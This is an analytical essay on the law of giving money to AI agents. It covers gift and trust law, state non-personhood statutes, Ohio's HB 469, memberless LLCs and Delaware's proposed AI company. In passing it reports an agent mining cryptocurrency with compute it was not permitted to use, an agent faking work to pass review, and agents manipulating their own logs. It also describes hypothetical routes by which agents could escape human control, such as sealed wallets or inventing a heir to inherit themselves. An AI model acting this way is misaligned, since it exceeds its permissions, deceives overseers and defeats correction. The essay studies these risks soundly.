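Some people object to restrictions for the AI systems' own sake. AI Frontiers names Jeff Sebo and Robert Long among the experts who think AI systems might be conscious or become so. Qu and colleagues find no conclusive evidence of self-consciousness in current language models. Salib and Goldstein avoid the question, but they suggest that if AI systems have welfare, the freedom to trade might serve it better than protections designed by people who don't know what is good for AI systems.

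Even if AI agents have interests, it doesn't follow that they should have money that no human can recover. Children have interests too, and adults manage their money. Salib and Goldstein note that most American states let minors cancel their contracts because children make foolish bargains, and that today's AI systems sometimes do too. They cite a chatbot that a customer talked into an 80% discount on an £8,000 order. If an agent that gullible controls its own savings, a competent fraudster may take them. Someone who cares about the agent should want a trustworthy person to be able to intervene.

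### Agents that earn or steal

Restricting gifts would achieve little if agents could easily get money elsewhere, and the evidence about how much they can earn is changing quickly. The *Remote Labor Index* tests agents on real freelance projects, such as floor plans, animations and data analysis, and people judge whether the work is at least as good as a professional's. In late 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects, the figure Qu and colleagues cite. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5. Developers have released newer models since.

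A rough estimate from these results suggests that such agents could be fairly close to breaking even. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the 240 projects were worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. If clients paid only for acceptable work, and if the successful projects were of average value, Fable 5 would earn about $95 per attempt and Opus 4.8 about $50. The testers set spending limits of $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for Opus 4.8. Actual spending was often below these limits, but the estimate leaves out the cost of finding clients and handling complaints.

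An agent could do much better by accepting only jobs it was good at, but it would have to recognise which jobs those were. The Center for AI Safety built an agent to judge work automatically, and it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. GPT-5.5 had faked one architectural image with an image generator instead of rendering its 3D model. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, add that the benchmark's projects are well defined and self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that an agent could do a whole job.

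In experiments where agents ran a small business for weeks or months, early versions made basic commercial mistakes, such as selling below cost. Later versions have done better, usually with people setting up the business and doing the physical work. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has found rapid progress under controlled conditions on many of the separate steps an agent would need to take to copy itself onto new computers. That is still some way from an agent surviving unaided on the open internet.

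Agents can also take resources without permission. The Alibaba agent that mined cryptocurrency used computing power its developers were already supplying, so it did not depend on a gift.

Gifts matter most to agents that can almost support themselves. They matter less as agents become better at earning, and a highly capable agent willing to steal may not need them at all. A restriction on giving could help for a while, perhaps only a few years, but it can't replace security against theft or the supervision of agents that earn their own money.

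### Which endowments the case reaches

The arguments for restriction are much more about people losing control of an agent than about the giving itself. They give little reason to forbid the $600 that sami received, because sami's creator could still shut it down. The same is true of gifts to Truth Terminal's foundation, since people there can spend the money, answer a lawsuit or turn off the bot. A prepaid cloud account is less serious than a wallet if the provider can suspend the account and the agent has no other funds.

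The case for restricting transfers is much stronger when nobody can recover the assets and the agent can use them to act without supervision. It is strongest if the agent can also move to another host, because then nobody can reliably stop it by taking back the money or shutting down a machine. An agent confined to one server falls in between, because its host can stop it, but any smart contracts it has already funded may continue to pay out.

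The size of a gift also matters, but even a small one can have an effect. A $5 tip makes little difference to an agent that spends $240 a day, but a thousand such tips would keep it running for about three weeks, and a single tip could briefly restart an agent that had run out of money. If that agent no longer has an operator, a small donor may be restarting something that nobody can control.

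## What the law does with a gift to something that cannot own property

American law treats an AI agent as a thing, so an agent that receives $50,000 does not own the money. To decide who does, if anyone, a court would turn to old rules about gifts, wills and abandoned goods. No court appears to have applied these rules to money given to an agent yet, so the answers are partly predictions.

### Gifts

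A gift normally takes effect when the giver intends to transfer ownership, delivers the thing, and the recipient accepts it. After that, the giver can't take it back. Someone who sends bitcoin to an agent's wallet usually meets the first two requirements, since a public message can show the intention and moving the coins out of the giver's control is delivery. Acceptance is the problem, because only someone able to take title can accept, and posting a thank-you note doesn't give the agent that ability.

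The simplest conclusion is that the gift fails and the giver still owns the coins. She could then demand them from whoever has the private key, much as she could demand a parcel that she had delivered to the wrong house. A giver who wanted to part with the money for good may not want this outcome, because her creditors could claim the coins, and investigators would want to know why her money was in the agent's wallet if the agent spent it on something illegal. To get the coins back, she would also have to find a person who can send them. If the only key is inside a sealed processor, the agent can still spend the coins and she can't, even though she owns them.

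A court could decide instead that the gift went to the operator. English courts have often treated gifts to clubs that are not legal persons as gifts to the members, because the giver plainly wanted to part with the money and the members are able to take it. In Truth Terminal's case, Ayrey held the wallet, so a court would probably have found that he owned Andreessen's bitcoin until he transferred it to the foundation. He may not have had a legal duty to spend it on the bot. A giver who only expresses a wish about how the recipient should use a gift doesn't create an enforceable obligation, and a jokey negotiation on X would be poor evidence of anything more.

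The approach fits less well if the giver wrote that the operator should get nothing, or if the operator had destroyed his copy of the key. The operator could also refuse the gift, since nobody has to accept one. He might not want to own the agent's funds if he expects to be sued over what it did.

The remaining possibility is abandonment, in which an owner gives up possession and ownership without choosing who gets the property next. The first person to take possession, meaning to keep it, becomes the new owner. Most courts would probably not call a gift to a particular agent abandonment, because the giver cares a great deal about who gets the money. If one did, the agent could not claim the coins as their finder, because it can't own property. They would go to the first person who obtained the key, possibly a hacker who had broken into the sealed processor. Hu and Fangting see a similar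 possibility in wildlife law, under which whoever captures a wild animal owns it. They imagine bounty markets in which people compete to recapture ownerless agents.

States also take custody of bank balances and other accounts that nobody has touched for several years. But these unclaimed-property laws require the business that holds the account to hand it over, and no business holds a wallet whose key exists only inside an agent's software.

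### Wills

Thelma Russell's will left everything she owned to Chester Quinn and her dog, Roxy. Quinn argued that she had meant him to have the whole estate and look after the dog. In 1968 the California Supreme Court held that the will gave half to Roxy and that, because a dog can't inherit, this half went to Russell's niece, her only heir.

A gift of $1 million to an AI agent in a will would probably fail in the same way. The money would go to whoever the will named to receive the rest of the estate or, if that was the agent, to the dead person's relatives.

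An AI agent's inability to own property can stop a gift made by will, because the money passes through a person, the executor, who collects the dead person's assets and distributes them. An executor who sent $1 million to an agent's wallet could have to repay the heirs.

A giver who expects this can avoid the executor. For instance, she could put the coins in a smart contract that pays the agent if she fails to check in for six months. Hu and Fangting describe ERC-7878, a 2025 proposal for an Ethereum technical standard that lets the owner of tokens record a will and appoint executors. The tokens pass to the inheritor after the death is announced and a waiting period ends. If the inheritor's address belonged to an agent, the relatives might have an excellent claim that the tokens were still part of the estate, but they would have trouble finding anyone who could return them.

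### "Control" in the commercial code

The Uniform Commercial Code is a model law on business transactions that the American states adopt, sometimes with changes. Its drafters added Article 12 in 2022, and most states have since enacted it. Article 12 covers "controllable electronic records", which include bitcoin and most other crypto tokens, and gives the word "control" a technical meaning.

A person has control of a token under Article 12 if she meets these conditions:

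- she can enjoy substantially all of its benefit;
- she has the exclusive power to prevent others from doing so, and to transfer control to someone else;
- she can readily identify herself as the holder of these powers, for which a cryptographic key is enough.

A power can count as "exclusive" for this purpose even if people share it or a program moves the token automatically.

Only a person can have control in this sense, and the code's definition of a person covers humans, companies and other legal entities. An operator who keeps a copy of the agent's key may therefore have Article 12 control even if he has promised never to use it. If the only key is sealed, the software can spend the tokens, but nobody has control of them under Article 12. Control doesn't by itself make anyone the owner. Article 12 mostly leaves the question of who acquires rights in a token to other law, including the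 law of gifts.

The article matters more once the agent starts spending. A buyer who obtains control of a token for value, in good faith and without notice of anyone else's property claim, takes it free of that claim. Suppose an agent pays a hosting company $2,000 for a month of server time, using coins that legally still belong to the giver. If the company has provided the servers and didn't know of her claim, it can probably keep the coins. Someone who received coins from the agent as a gift couldn't rely on this rule. So a giver whose gift has failed can claim fewer of the coins each time the agent buys something.

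### A trust to keep an agent running

People who want to provide for an agent can lawfully use a trust instead of giving it money. A trustee holds title to the property and must use it as the trust's terms require. Usually the trust benefits a person, who can go to court if the trustee neglects these duties. Neither an agent nor a dog can be a beneficiary of this kind, but the law does allow trusts for dogs.

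Section 408 of the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most states have adopted, allows trusts for the care of animals. The animal must be alive during the founder's lifetime, and the trust ends when the animal dies. Since an animal can't sue, a person named in the trust or appointed by a court enforces it.

Courts upheld some arrangements like this long before the code. In 1950 an Ohio appeals court considered the will of George Searight, who had left $1,000 to pay for the care of his dog Trixie at 75 cents a day. The court calculated that the money, with interest, would last about four years, and allowed the arrangement.

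Software isn't an animal, so section 408 doesn't apply. Section 409 covers other purposes that are neither charitable nor for the benefit of a definite person, such as tending a grave. A trust to keep a particular agent running could probably qualify. The standard version limits enforcement of such a trust to 21 years, although some states, including Delaware, allow longer.

The purpose would have to be lawful, achievable and consistent with public policy, and a court might reject one that seemed pointless. In 1882 an English court refused to enforce a will that told trustees to block up most of the rooms in a house for twenty years. An agent that maintained a useful archive would be easier to defend than one that started up every five minutes with no task to perform.

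The trust's terms could require the trustee to pay for servers and model access, keep backups, and switch to a similar model if the original disappeared. If he didn't pay the server bill, the enforcer could ask a court to replace him or order him to restart the agent. A trustee could therefore have an enforceable duty to keep an agent running. The duty wouldn't require him to break the law, and it would probably lapse if no company would supply a suitable model or host the agent.

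If a trust holds more money than its purpose requires, a court can also return the excess to the giver or the giver's heirs. A cheap agent might cost a dollar an hour to run, or about $184,000 over 21 years, ignoring interest and price changes. A court could well find that a $5 million fund was far too big. The trustee might reply that the agent could use the rest to run a better model or more copies of itself, so the trust's terms should specify what "keeping it running" means.

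This arrangement leaves a human in charge of the money, unlike an irrecoverable endowment. The trustee can stop paying for the agent if its behaviour becomes dangerous. People harmed by the way the trust is run can sue the trustee in that role and, if they win, collect from the fund. A trust should appeal to a giver who just wants the agent to keep running, because a trustee can fix a broken server, but it would be useless to one who wants the agent to escape human control. If the terms required the trustee to send the whole fund to a wallet with a sealed key, the trust would have all the problems of an outright gift.

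### When the operator dies

An operator's heirs can inherit an agent and its wallet like any other property, but they may not have the key or even know that the agent exists. In Hu and Fangting's fictional standard, dated 2035, every agent on a blockchain must have a human owner and a designated heir. When a registry reports the owner's death, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If the heir doesn't, verified humans vote on a new owner. If too few people vote, the agent goes to a community-governed commons, a variation on the old rule that ownerless property goes to the state.

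The paper then describes attacks on its own design, with large language models playing both sides. In one attack, thieves bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead and take over her agents. In another, attackers suppress news of a real death so that whoever has the dead owner's keys can keep collecting the profits. A contract that transfers a valuable agent when a named person dies also gives others a motive to kill that person. Staked witnesses, waiting periods and identity checks reduce some of these dangers, but each brings back an institution that blockchains were supposed to make unnecessary.

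In the last attack, the agent invents a person and hires people to pass identity checks in that person's name. It makes the invented person heir to the agent, so when the owner dies, the agent in effect inherits itself, with all the paperwork in order.

This is a thought experiment about software nobody has built, so it isn't evidence of how often such things would happen. The paper acknowledges that the design is also weak because compliance is voluntary, and developers who don't want their agents to have owners can leave out the inheritance functions. The standard would mostly help conscientious operators, who can already leave a copy of the key and some instructions with a lawyer.

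Hu and Fangting leave open whether an heir could refuse to inherit an agent. Under American law, heirs can generally disclaim an inheritance, and an heir might be wise to do so if the agent had been running unsupervised for a year. If everyone entitled to the agent refused it, it would normally pass to the state, which might be unable to open the agent's wallet.

### The four enacted laws

Some states have passed laws saying that AI systems are not legal persons. AI Frontiers counts bills of this kind in 12 states since 2022 and lists Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee as having enacted one. Although they are grouped together here, the four laws differ in their wording.

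Idaho was the first state to pass such a law. According to LegiScan's *ID H0720* (2022), the governor signed it on March 31, 2022, and it took effect that July. Under the Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood". The law also protects the status of companies, municipalities and other entities that Idaho already recognised. It is in a chapter about who can be a party to a lawsuit, and AI was not its main target. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) recounts that the law's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots.

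The Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) forbids any "governmental entity" to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI, animals, plants, land, weather or astronomical objects. Governmental entities include courts, the legislature, local councils and agencies that make rules or decide cases. A private person who sends coins to an AI agent therefore does not break this law.

The code defines legal personhood as "the legal rights and obligations" of an individual or of another kind of person, which might mean all of those rights and obligations or any of them. If it means all of them, an agency that let an AI agent hold one insured account, but gave it no other rights, might not be granting it personhood. The original version of North Dakota's 2023 bill would have closed this gap, because it forbade granting AI systems personhood "or any right personhood entails".

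But North Dakota dropped that language before the bill passed. Liebman explains that the final law only defines "person" generally for the state's statutes and doesn't prohibit anyone from granting personhood. AI Frontiers nevertheless counts it among four laws that ban AI personhood. Liebman's description is more reliable here because he compares the bill with the enacted law.

Tennessee's law, from April 2026, is also a definition. The legislation tracker FastDemocracy summarises it as saying that a "person" in the state's code does not include artificial intelligence, an algorithm, a software program, computer hardware or any type of machine. The original proposal, as described in LegiList's *SB 837*, also defined "life", "human being" and "natural person".

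These laws change little about gifts to agents, because an agent already couldn't take title before they passed. In a dispute over an agent's wallet, a Utah judge would still have to choose among the giver, the operator and perhaps a finder, without guidance from the state's law. The Idaho and Utah laws contain no penalty for the giver, and a definition of "person" doesn't penalize anyone either.

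### The broader bills

Newer bills address an AI system's assets directly. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in September 2025, would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and bar them from marrying, serving as company officers or owning property. It would make an AI system's owner or user responsible for harm the system causes, and would attribute any assets associated with the system to the person responsible for it.

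The bill has made little progress. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page lists three hearings in October and November 2025, at which the Alliance for Secure AI supported the bill and TechNet, a technology industry association, opposed it. Claggett chairs the committee considering it. In November 2026 he said that none of the eight AI bills before the committee was ready for a vote, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*. If the legislature doesn't pass the bill by mid-December, someone would have to introduce it again.

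Missouri's House bill is nearly identical. According to the summary in the Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746*, an AI system could not own, control or hold title to property, and its assets would be attributed to a human or a recognised organisation responsible for it. Missouri senators had their own bill, SB 859. Wisconsin's AB 959 would have denied AI systems any rights or responsibilities under the law. In Oklahoma, Representative Cody Maynard proposed House Bill 3546, which Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) describes as a ban on personhood for AI. None of these three states was among the four that AI Frontiers listed in September 2026 as having enacted a law.

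### One gift under the Ohio bill

Suppose Ohio passed Claggett's bill and a woman in Dayton then sent $50,000 in bitcoin to an agent. A company in California wrote the agent's software, and a man in Columbus installed it, gave it a goal and sealed its key in a processor so that only the software can spend the money. The agent now pays for its own server.

The agent would count as an AI system under the bill, which covers any software that can simulate humanlike learning or problem solving, so it couldn't own the bitcoin. The bill would also forbid recognising it as capable of "controlling" digital assets, but the software could still sign transactions.

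The bitcoin must then be attributed to "the person responsible for the AI system's development, deployment, or operation". The clause covers all assets "generated, managed, or otherwise associated with an AI system", which surely includes the balance in the agent's wallet. The California company developed this agent, the man in Columbus deployed it, and arguably nobody operates it. The bill has no rule for choosing between the company and the man. A court would probably pick the man, since he started the agent and set up its wallet. The woman did neither, so the clause could take the bitcoin from her even if the ordinary law of gifts would have left it with her.

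"Attributed" might mean that the man owns the bitcoin, or only that courts and creditors may treat it as his. He can't spend it in either case. The state's official summary, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), repeats "attributed" without explaining it.

Suppose the agent spends $5,000 on a phishing campaign and cheats someone out of $30,000. The bill would void any attempt to hold the agent liable. Responsibility would fall on the "owner or user who directed or employed the AI", and the bill counts anyone who deploys an AI system as an owner. The victim could therefore sue the man in Columbus. The bill would also require him to maintain "proper oversight and control measures", and sealing away the only key would be strong evidence that he hadn't.

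If the victim wins, the man has to pay from his own savings, because he can't reach the $45,000 left in the wallet. A judge can order him to hand over the bitcoin, but courts generally don't punish people for failing to do the impossible. The judge may be less lenient if the man himself made it impossible. If he is broke, the victim may get nothing while the agent continues to spend. The victim is even worse off if the man has died penniless or nobody knows who he is.

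The woman in Dayton would owe no penalty, because the bill has none for people who give money to an AI system, and she isn't an owner unless she "exercises authority" over the agent. The bill also doesn't declare her transfer void, though it does so for marriages to AI systems and the appointment of AI systems as company officers. Even if it did declare the transfer void, that wouldn't return the bitcoin.

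The clause also has a drafting problem unrelated to gifts. If an investment firm uses AI to manage a client's savings, those savings are assets "managed" by an AI system, so the clause, taken literally, would attribute them to the firm. No sensible court would accept this, but the bill should have an exception for property that already has a known owner. *Married to the Wrong Idea*, by the Consumer Choice Center, an advocacy group, objects more generally that the bill would undermine property rights in digital assets and interfere with smart contracts. This objection has some force because the word "managed" is so broad.

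### The debate over these laws

Supporters' main practical argument is that people should not be able to escape blame by pointing to an AI. Claggett told News From The States that courts must be able to find that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind". Maynard told Public Radio Tulsa that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, and he worries that makers of self-driving cars might try to blame the AI for a crash.

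A company can't currently escape liability merely by blaming its software, since the software isn't a person anyone could sue instead. So these laws protect against a change a court or legislature might make later. That is a reasonable goal, but it doesn't explain why Ohio's bill needs to declare that AI systems are not sentient. The bill's rules on oversight and liability would work just as well without that declaration.

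An agent's owner might also lose an asset if the agent became a person. The Idaho Freedom Foundation supported an earlier version of Idaho's law on the grounds that property rights include the right to own and control technology. The same reasoning suggests that lawmakers should be careful with a clause that reassigns everything "associated with" an AI system.

Other reasons are moral or religious. In the Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), Senator Mark Pody distinguishes man-made systems from "God-created life", and his co-sponsor Michele Reneau mentions people who died by suicide after becoming attached to chatbots. However, defining "person" doesn't make a chatbot safer for a teenager. According to WVXU's *AI in high schools, in identity theft and in porn among bills* (2026), Claggett said Ohio's bill is less about marriage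 than about keeping AI out of financial and legal decisions. But the bill's asset clause is written on the assumption that AI systems will keep managing money, and only sets out who owns it.

Liebman, a law professor who works on animal rights, argues that Idaho and Utah misunderstand what a legal person is. On the dominant theory, a legal person is anything to which the law gives rights or duties. Companies and ships qualify, so being human can't be the test. The sponsor of Utah's bill said it identified personhood with "a human being, and that's it", yet companies remain legal persons in Utah. He described his bill badly, but that doesn't make the policy wrong, because if the law confers personhood, a legislature can decide not to confer it.

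Liebman also discusses a rival theory that treats personhood as a bundle of separate rights and duties. Under that theory, a legislature could give agents the limited status that Qu and colleagues suggest, which would let victims sue an agent, without also giving the agent a right to vote, marry or demand to be left running. A ban on personhood as a whole makes such a compromise harder.

AI Frontiers opposes the bans for a similar reason and adds that laws are difficult to undo once passed. This is somewhat overstated, since a later legislature can repeal any of these statutes by an ordinary vote. But the bans do prevent judges from working out a limited status case by case, which some people will see as an advantage. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which goes to court on behalf of animals, is instead challenging Utah's law as vague and unconstitutional in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief*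 (2025).

AI Frontiers also points out that the enacted laws deny personhood to AI systems but don't settle whether an AI system may run a company. A company is already a legal person and can own whatever someone gives it.

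## Companies that hold assets for an agent

One person can set up a limited liability company, or LLC, by filing a short form and paying a fee. The company's owners, called members, generally don't have to pay its debts. Its operating agreement, a private contract, can set almost any rules for who makes the decisions. Someone who wants to fund an agent can therefore give money to an LLC whose operating agreement requires it to follow the decisions of the agent's software. The gift doesn't fail, because the company can accept and own the money.

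In an ordinary LLC, the members can still rewrite the operating agreement and take the money out. Lawyers disagree about whether a company can keep following software's instructions after everyone who could overrule the software has left.

### The zero-member company

Shawn Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, proposed a way to do this. The technique has four steps, as restated by Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*:

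1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She has the company adopt an operating agreement under which it acts as an autonomous system determines.
3. She transfers to the company the machines and intellectual property that the system needs. (An endowment could go in at this point too.)
4. She withdraws, and nobody replaces her.

The software is still not a legal person, but it now directs one, and no human inside the company can overrule it. Its output has to be verifiable, so that a court can tell what the agreement requires, but the software doesn't have to be intelligent. It also needs a way to respond to lawsuits, because a company that ignores one usually loses by default. Bayern suggests that the founder could hire a lawyer on retainer before she leaves.

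Laws that deny AI systems personhood don't obviously prevent this arrangement, since a court that enforces the agreement is recognising the company's rights rather than the AI system's. Ohio's proposed ban on AI company officers wouldn't obviously prevent it either, because Bayern's company doesn't need to appoint the software to any position. Its agreement can refer to the program's output, just as a loan contract can refer to a published interest rate.

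### Whether the law would dissolve it

The lawyer Matthew Scherer disputes the fourth step in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2019). He argues that courts would not let an LLC continue once its only member had left. As Bayern reports the argument, a memberless company might fit the literal words of some statutes but would violate their intent and structure, and judges would stop it as they stop other technical abuses.

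Judging by the wording of the statutes, whether a limited liability company can continue without members depends on the state. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that many states have adopted, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. But this rule isn't on the act's list of rules that an operating agreement may not change, so a founder can apparently override it in the agreement.

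Delaware and New York also dissolve an LLC that has no members, unless a new member joins within a grace period, normally 90 days in Delaware and 180 in New York. The operating agreement can set a different period, so a founder might set it at 500 years, but a judge could easily treat that as evasion. Scherer's objection is strong in those two states. Under the uniform act, its strength depends more on what courts would tolerate, although a judge might reason that an operating agreement is an agreement of the members and can't remain in force once there are none.

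Bayern describes two fallbacks. In the first, the founder creates companies A and B, makes each a member of the other, and then leaves both. Each company still has a member, so the rule about memberless companies never applies. Corporate law often stops a corporation from voting its own shares through a company it controls, but LLC statutes typically have no such rule.

The other fallback keeps the human members but makes them powerless. For example, the agreement might require all fifty members, who live in different countries and have never met, to consent to any change. A court would find this hard to condemn, because small companies often require large majorities and sometimes deadlock by accident for long periods.

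Bayern adds that the technique has to work in only one state, since other states normally apply the law of the place where a company was formed to its internal governance. He also notes that such a company is still subject to regulation and that a state could try to dissolve it.

Dissolving a company may achieve little if only the agent's software has the key to the company's wallet. A dissolved company is supposed to pay its debts and distribute what is left, which requires a person who can reach the assets.

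### Hidden controllers

Lynn LoPucki, a law professor, thinks Bayern is right about the law and finds this alarming. His *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) says that "the survival of the human race may depend" on rejecting Bayern's premises. He expects companies controlled by algorithms to prosper first in crime and terrorism, where a program has the advantage that it can't go to prison. Controlling a company also gives the program an identity, so it can trade and build up wealth without revealing that it is a program. Companies can move between jurisdictions that compete for their fees, which makes it hard for any one government to impose a rule that others reject.

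The part about crime is less persuasive, because human criminals already hide behind shell companies, and an agent with a crypto wallet can commit fraud without one. A company matters more to an agent that needs a bank account, a lease or employees.

LoPucki's best point is that American governments often don't know who controls the companies they register. The form that creates an ordinary Delaware LLC doesn't have to name any member or manager. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021, required most small companies to tell the Treasury which individuals owned at least a quarter of them or had substantial control, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. Even the original rule assumed that some individual was in control. The founder of a memberless company might truthfully have had nobody to report, though a blank form would have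 been a useful warning.

### Wyoming and Manfred

Several states recognise businesses governed by blockchain software (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). The best-known law, passed in Wyoming in 2021, lets a decentralised autonomous organisation (a group that usually votes with crypto tokens on how to use shared funds) register as an LLC with a smart contract as its manager.

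Wyoming's form gives an agent less independence than its name suggests. The organisation must have at least one member, and if a smart contract manages it, someone must be able to update the contract. It dissolves if it approves no proposals and takes no action for a year, though an active agent could prevent that by itself. A company can be a member, so a founder could presumably still try Bayern's circle of companies that own each other.

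An agent called Manfred supposedly went further in May 2026 and formed a company in Ohio. An entry in the state's business register would show that the company exists, but not that software formed it unaided, because the filing office doesn't see who filled in the form. The claim also doesn't establish who the company's members are or who else can spend its money. If a human is the member and has the passwords, it is an ordinary company, even if Manfred did some of the paperwork.

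Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, has said that an agent probably could not start an LLC there because the state's rules include "human touches" (quoted in Government Technology). She now wants to test a kind of company that an agent could run.

### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

More than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its company law matters well beyond the state. The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes a subcommittee, formed after a legislative resolution, that was working on a trial of AI agents in corporate governance. The resulting draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated June 2.

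The proposal would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC, a company managed by an AI agent. At first AICs could exist only in a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which the state may waive some of its rules. A committee with ten voting members, including the secretary of state, the attorney general and the chief justice, would decide which applicants to admit, and nobody could appeal those decisions.

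An AIC must have exactly one member. If it has none, it dissolves, and the operating agreement can't change this, so Bayern's fourth step would end the company. An AIC can't be the member of another AIC, but an ordinary Delaware LLC can. During the trial, the member could not be a human, because only companies and other entities may apply. In theory, the member could be one of two LLCs that own each other. The committee would probably notice this, since applicants must supply names and a human contact, but the public might not, because the applicants' records would be exempt from disclosure. The AIC's certificate names its member, but if that member is an LLC, public records may not show who owns it.

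The member has to keep the company "adequately capitalized". Besides being able to pay its debts on time and having enough capital for its business, the AIC must satisfy

A > L + M and cash ≥ M,

where A is its total assets, L its liabilities, including possible ones, and M a minimum that the secretary of state sets. Cash means money, ordinary bank balances and very safe short-term securities. Suppose M is $100,000. An AIC with $5 million in bitcoin, $50,000 in the bank and no debts would pass the first test and fail the second.

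The agent must keep a signed record of every action it takes. It may do any lawful business except banking, but only with other entities, so it can't sell to individuals. Before dealing with anyone, it must disclose who its member is, that the test is temporary and that Delaware doesn't endorse it. The applicant must swear that it can terminate the agent. Each test may last up to 24 months and the sandbox up to 30. The act expires 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extends it.

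The agent would have less power in court than the bill's promoters suggest. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) write in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* that an AIC could sue at the agent's direction, but under the draft only the member may start a lawsuit to enforce the company's rights. John Nay founded Norm Ai, which sells AI for legal work.

Quinn reported on November 19, 2026 that nobody had introduced the bill in the legislature, which returns in January. To pass, the bill needs the votes of three-fifths of each house because it imposes a tax.

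### Who pays when an AIC causes harm

John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who drafted the bill, told Spotlight Delaware that the liability shield is the incentive to join. The member generally wouldn't have to pay for what the agent does. The member would lose this protection if it used the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law, if it knowingly or carelessly let the company act outside its stated purpose, or if the company was undercapitalized. The draft counts a violation as "willful" even if the member didn't know about it but should have.

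The capital rule could leave the member with much less protection from liability than Zeberkiewicz intends. Suppose an AIC has $200,000, the minimum is still $100,000, and the agent causes $1 million of damage. The company was adequately capitalized when it acted, so the victim can't sue the member merely because the AIC was the member's agent. But the company now owes $1 million and needs assets of more than $1.1 million to be adequately capitalized again. Under the draft, the member must add capital "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and creditors can enforce this duty. Read literally, this requires the member to put in another $900,000.

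Under another clause, a member isn't liable for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" solely because it is the member. The legislature should settle which clause prevails before anyone forms an AIC; otherwise a court would have to decide. If the duty to add capital doesn't cover damage claims, the victim gets at most what the company has. If it does, the member is close to being a guarantor, which helps the victim only if the member has money. An applicant must prove that it is adequately capitalized when it applies, but the draft doesn't clearly require it to remain so.

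Critics mostly assume that the shield would work. James Comer, chair of the House oversight committee, wrote to Delaware's governor that the plan could protect AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless harm. Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) also quotes Frank Burns, a Democratic state representative, who thinks the plan would "encourage riskier models to be used". WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* quotes the law professor David Hoffman, who called the idea "a solution in search of a problem". Patibanda-Sanchez describes the aim as defining who is liable.

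Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a law firm's review of the debate, points out that managers of ordinary companies behave partly because they could lose their jobs, their reputations or their freedom, and that an AI manager faces none of these risks. This is a better reason for concern than the money alone. A related problem is that much of the law depends on what somebody knew or intended. The draft deals with this by presuming that an agent knows whatever it can derive from its training and intends the foreseeable consequences of its acts. That makes it easier to hold the company liable, but it doesn't deter the software.

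The activity log is also a limited safeguard, because the agent writes it. Fasken cites recent incidents in which agents manipulated records. Krista Griffith, a state representative on the subcommittee, told Delaware Public Media that an attorney would review the logs, but the June draft does not require this.

Delaware would probably gain more from keeping its position as the place where companies register than from the fees on AICs, which some critics suspect are its main motive. Taxes and fees from companies bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez has called a new type of company a potential "huge benefit". But each AIC would pay an annual tax of $1,000, so even 10,000 would bring in only $10 million. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, raises a different conflict of interest: Patibanda-Sanchez would run the programme she is promoting,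 and Nay's firm is building it.

### Would givers use it?

Suppose an admirer wants to put $5 million into an AIC for an agent to use as it likes. The company would need a reasonably detailed statement of purpose, and "whatever the agent wants" seems unlikely to qualify. A court could dissolve the company for acting outside its stated purpose. The member could also take money out, as long as enough capital remained, or close the company and keep whatever was left after paying its debts. Legally, then, the member could always recover the endowment, but the member might not be the person who gave it.

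The draft bill requires the applicant to be able to stop the agent, but it doesn't require anyone other than the agent to have the keys to its wallet. If the only key is sealed, switching off the agent would leave the company's coins inaccessible. Adding a sentence that requires the member to hold a working key could fix this.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that a ban on autonomous commerce would fail, and that the activity will move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure unless the United States gives it an accountable legal form. An AIC would be easier to supervise than an ownerless wallet, but the form is voluntary. A giver who wants to put assets beyond human reach gains nothing from a company with a named member, a capital requirement and an official who can order it dissolved, and can send the coins to a wallet instead. The draft would therefore attract few of the endowments that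 cause the most concern. Its main users would probably be businesses that already run agents and want to limit their liability.

### The Bermuda Declaration

Bourn Collier, a lawyer in Bermuda, wants the law to recognise the agent itself. According to a press release on GlobeNewswire (2026), he wrote the "Bermuda Declaration on Sovereign Agents" with help from Claude and announced it in July. Eight of its twelve articles make claims for agents, including the capacity to hold and defend property in their own names. The other four set out responsibilities, such as accepting legitimate authority and answering for subordinate agents. Seven agents have affirmed the declaration on a test network. It has no legal force, and a program's affirmation is weak evidence that the program would comply with it.

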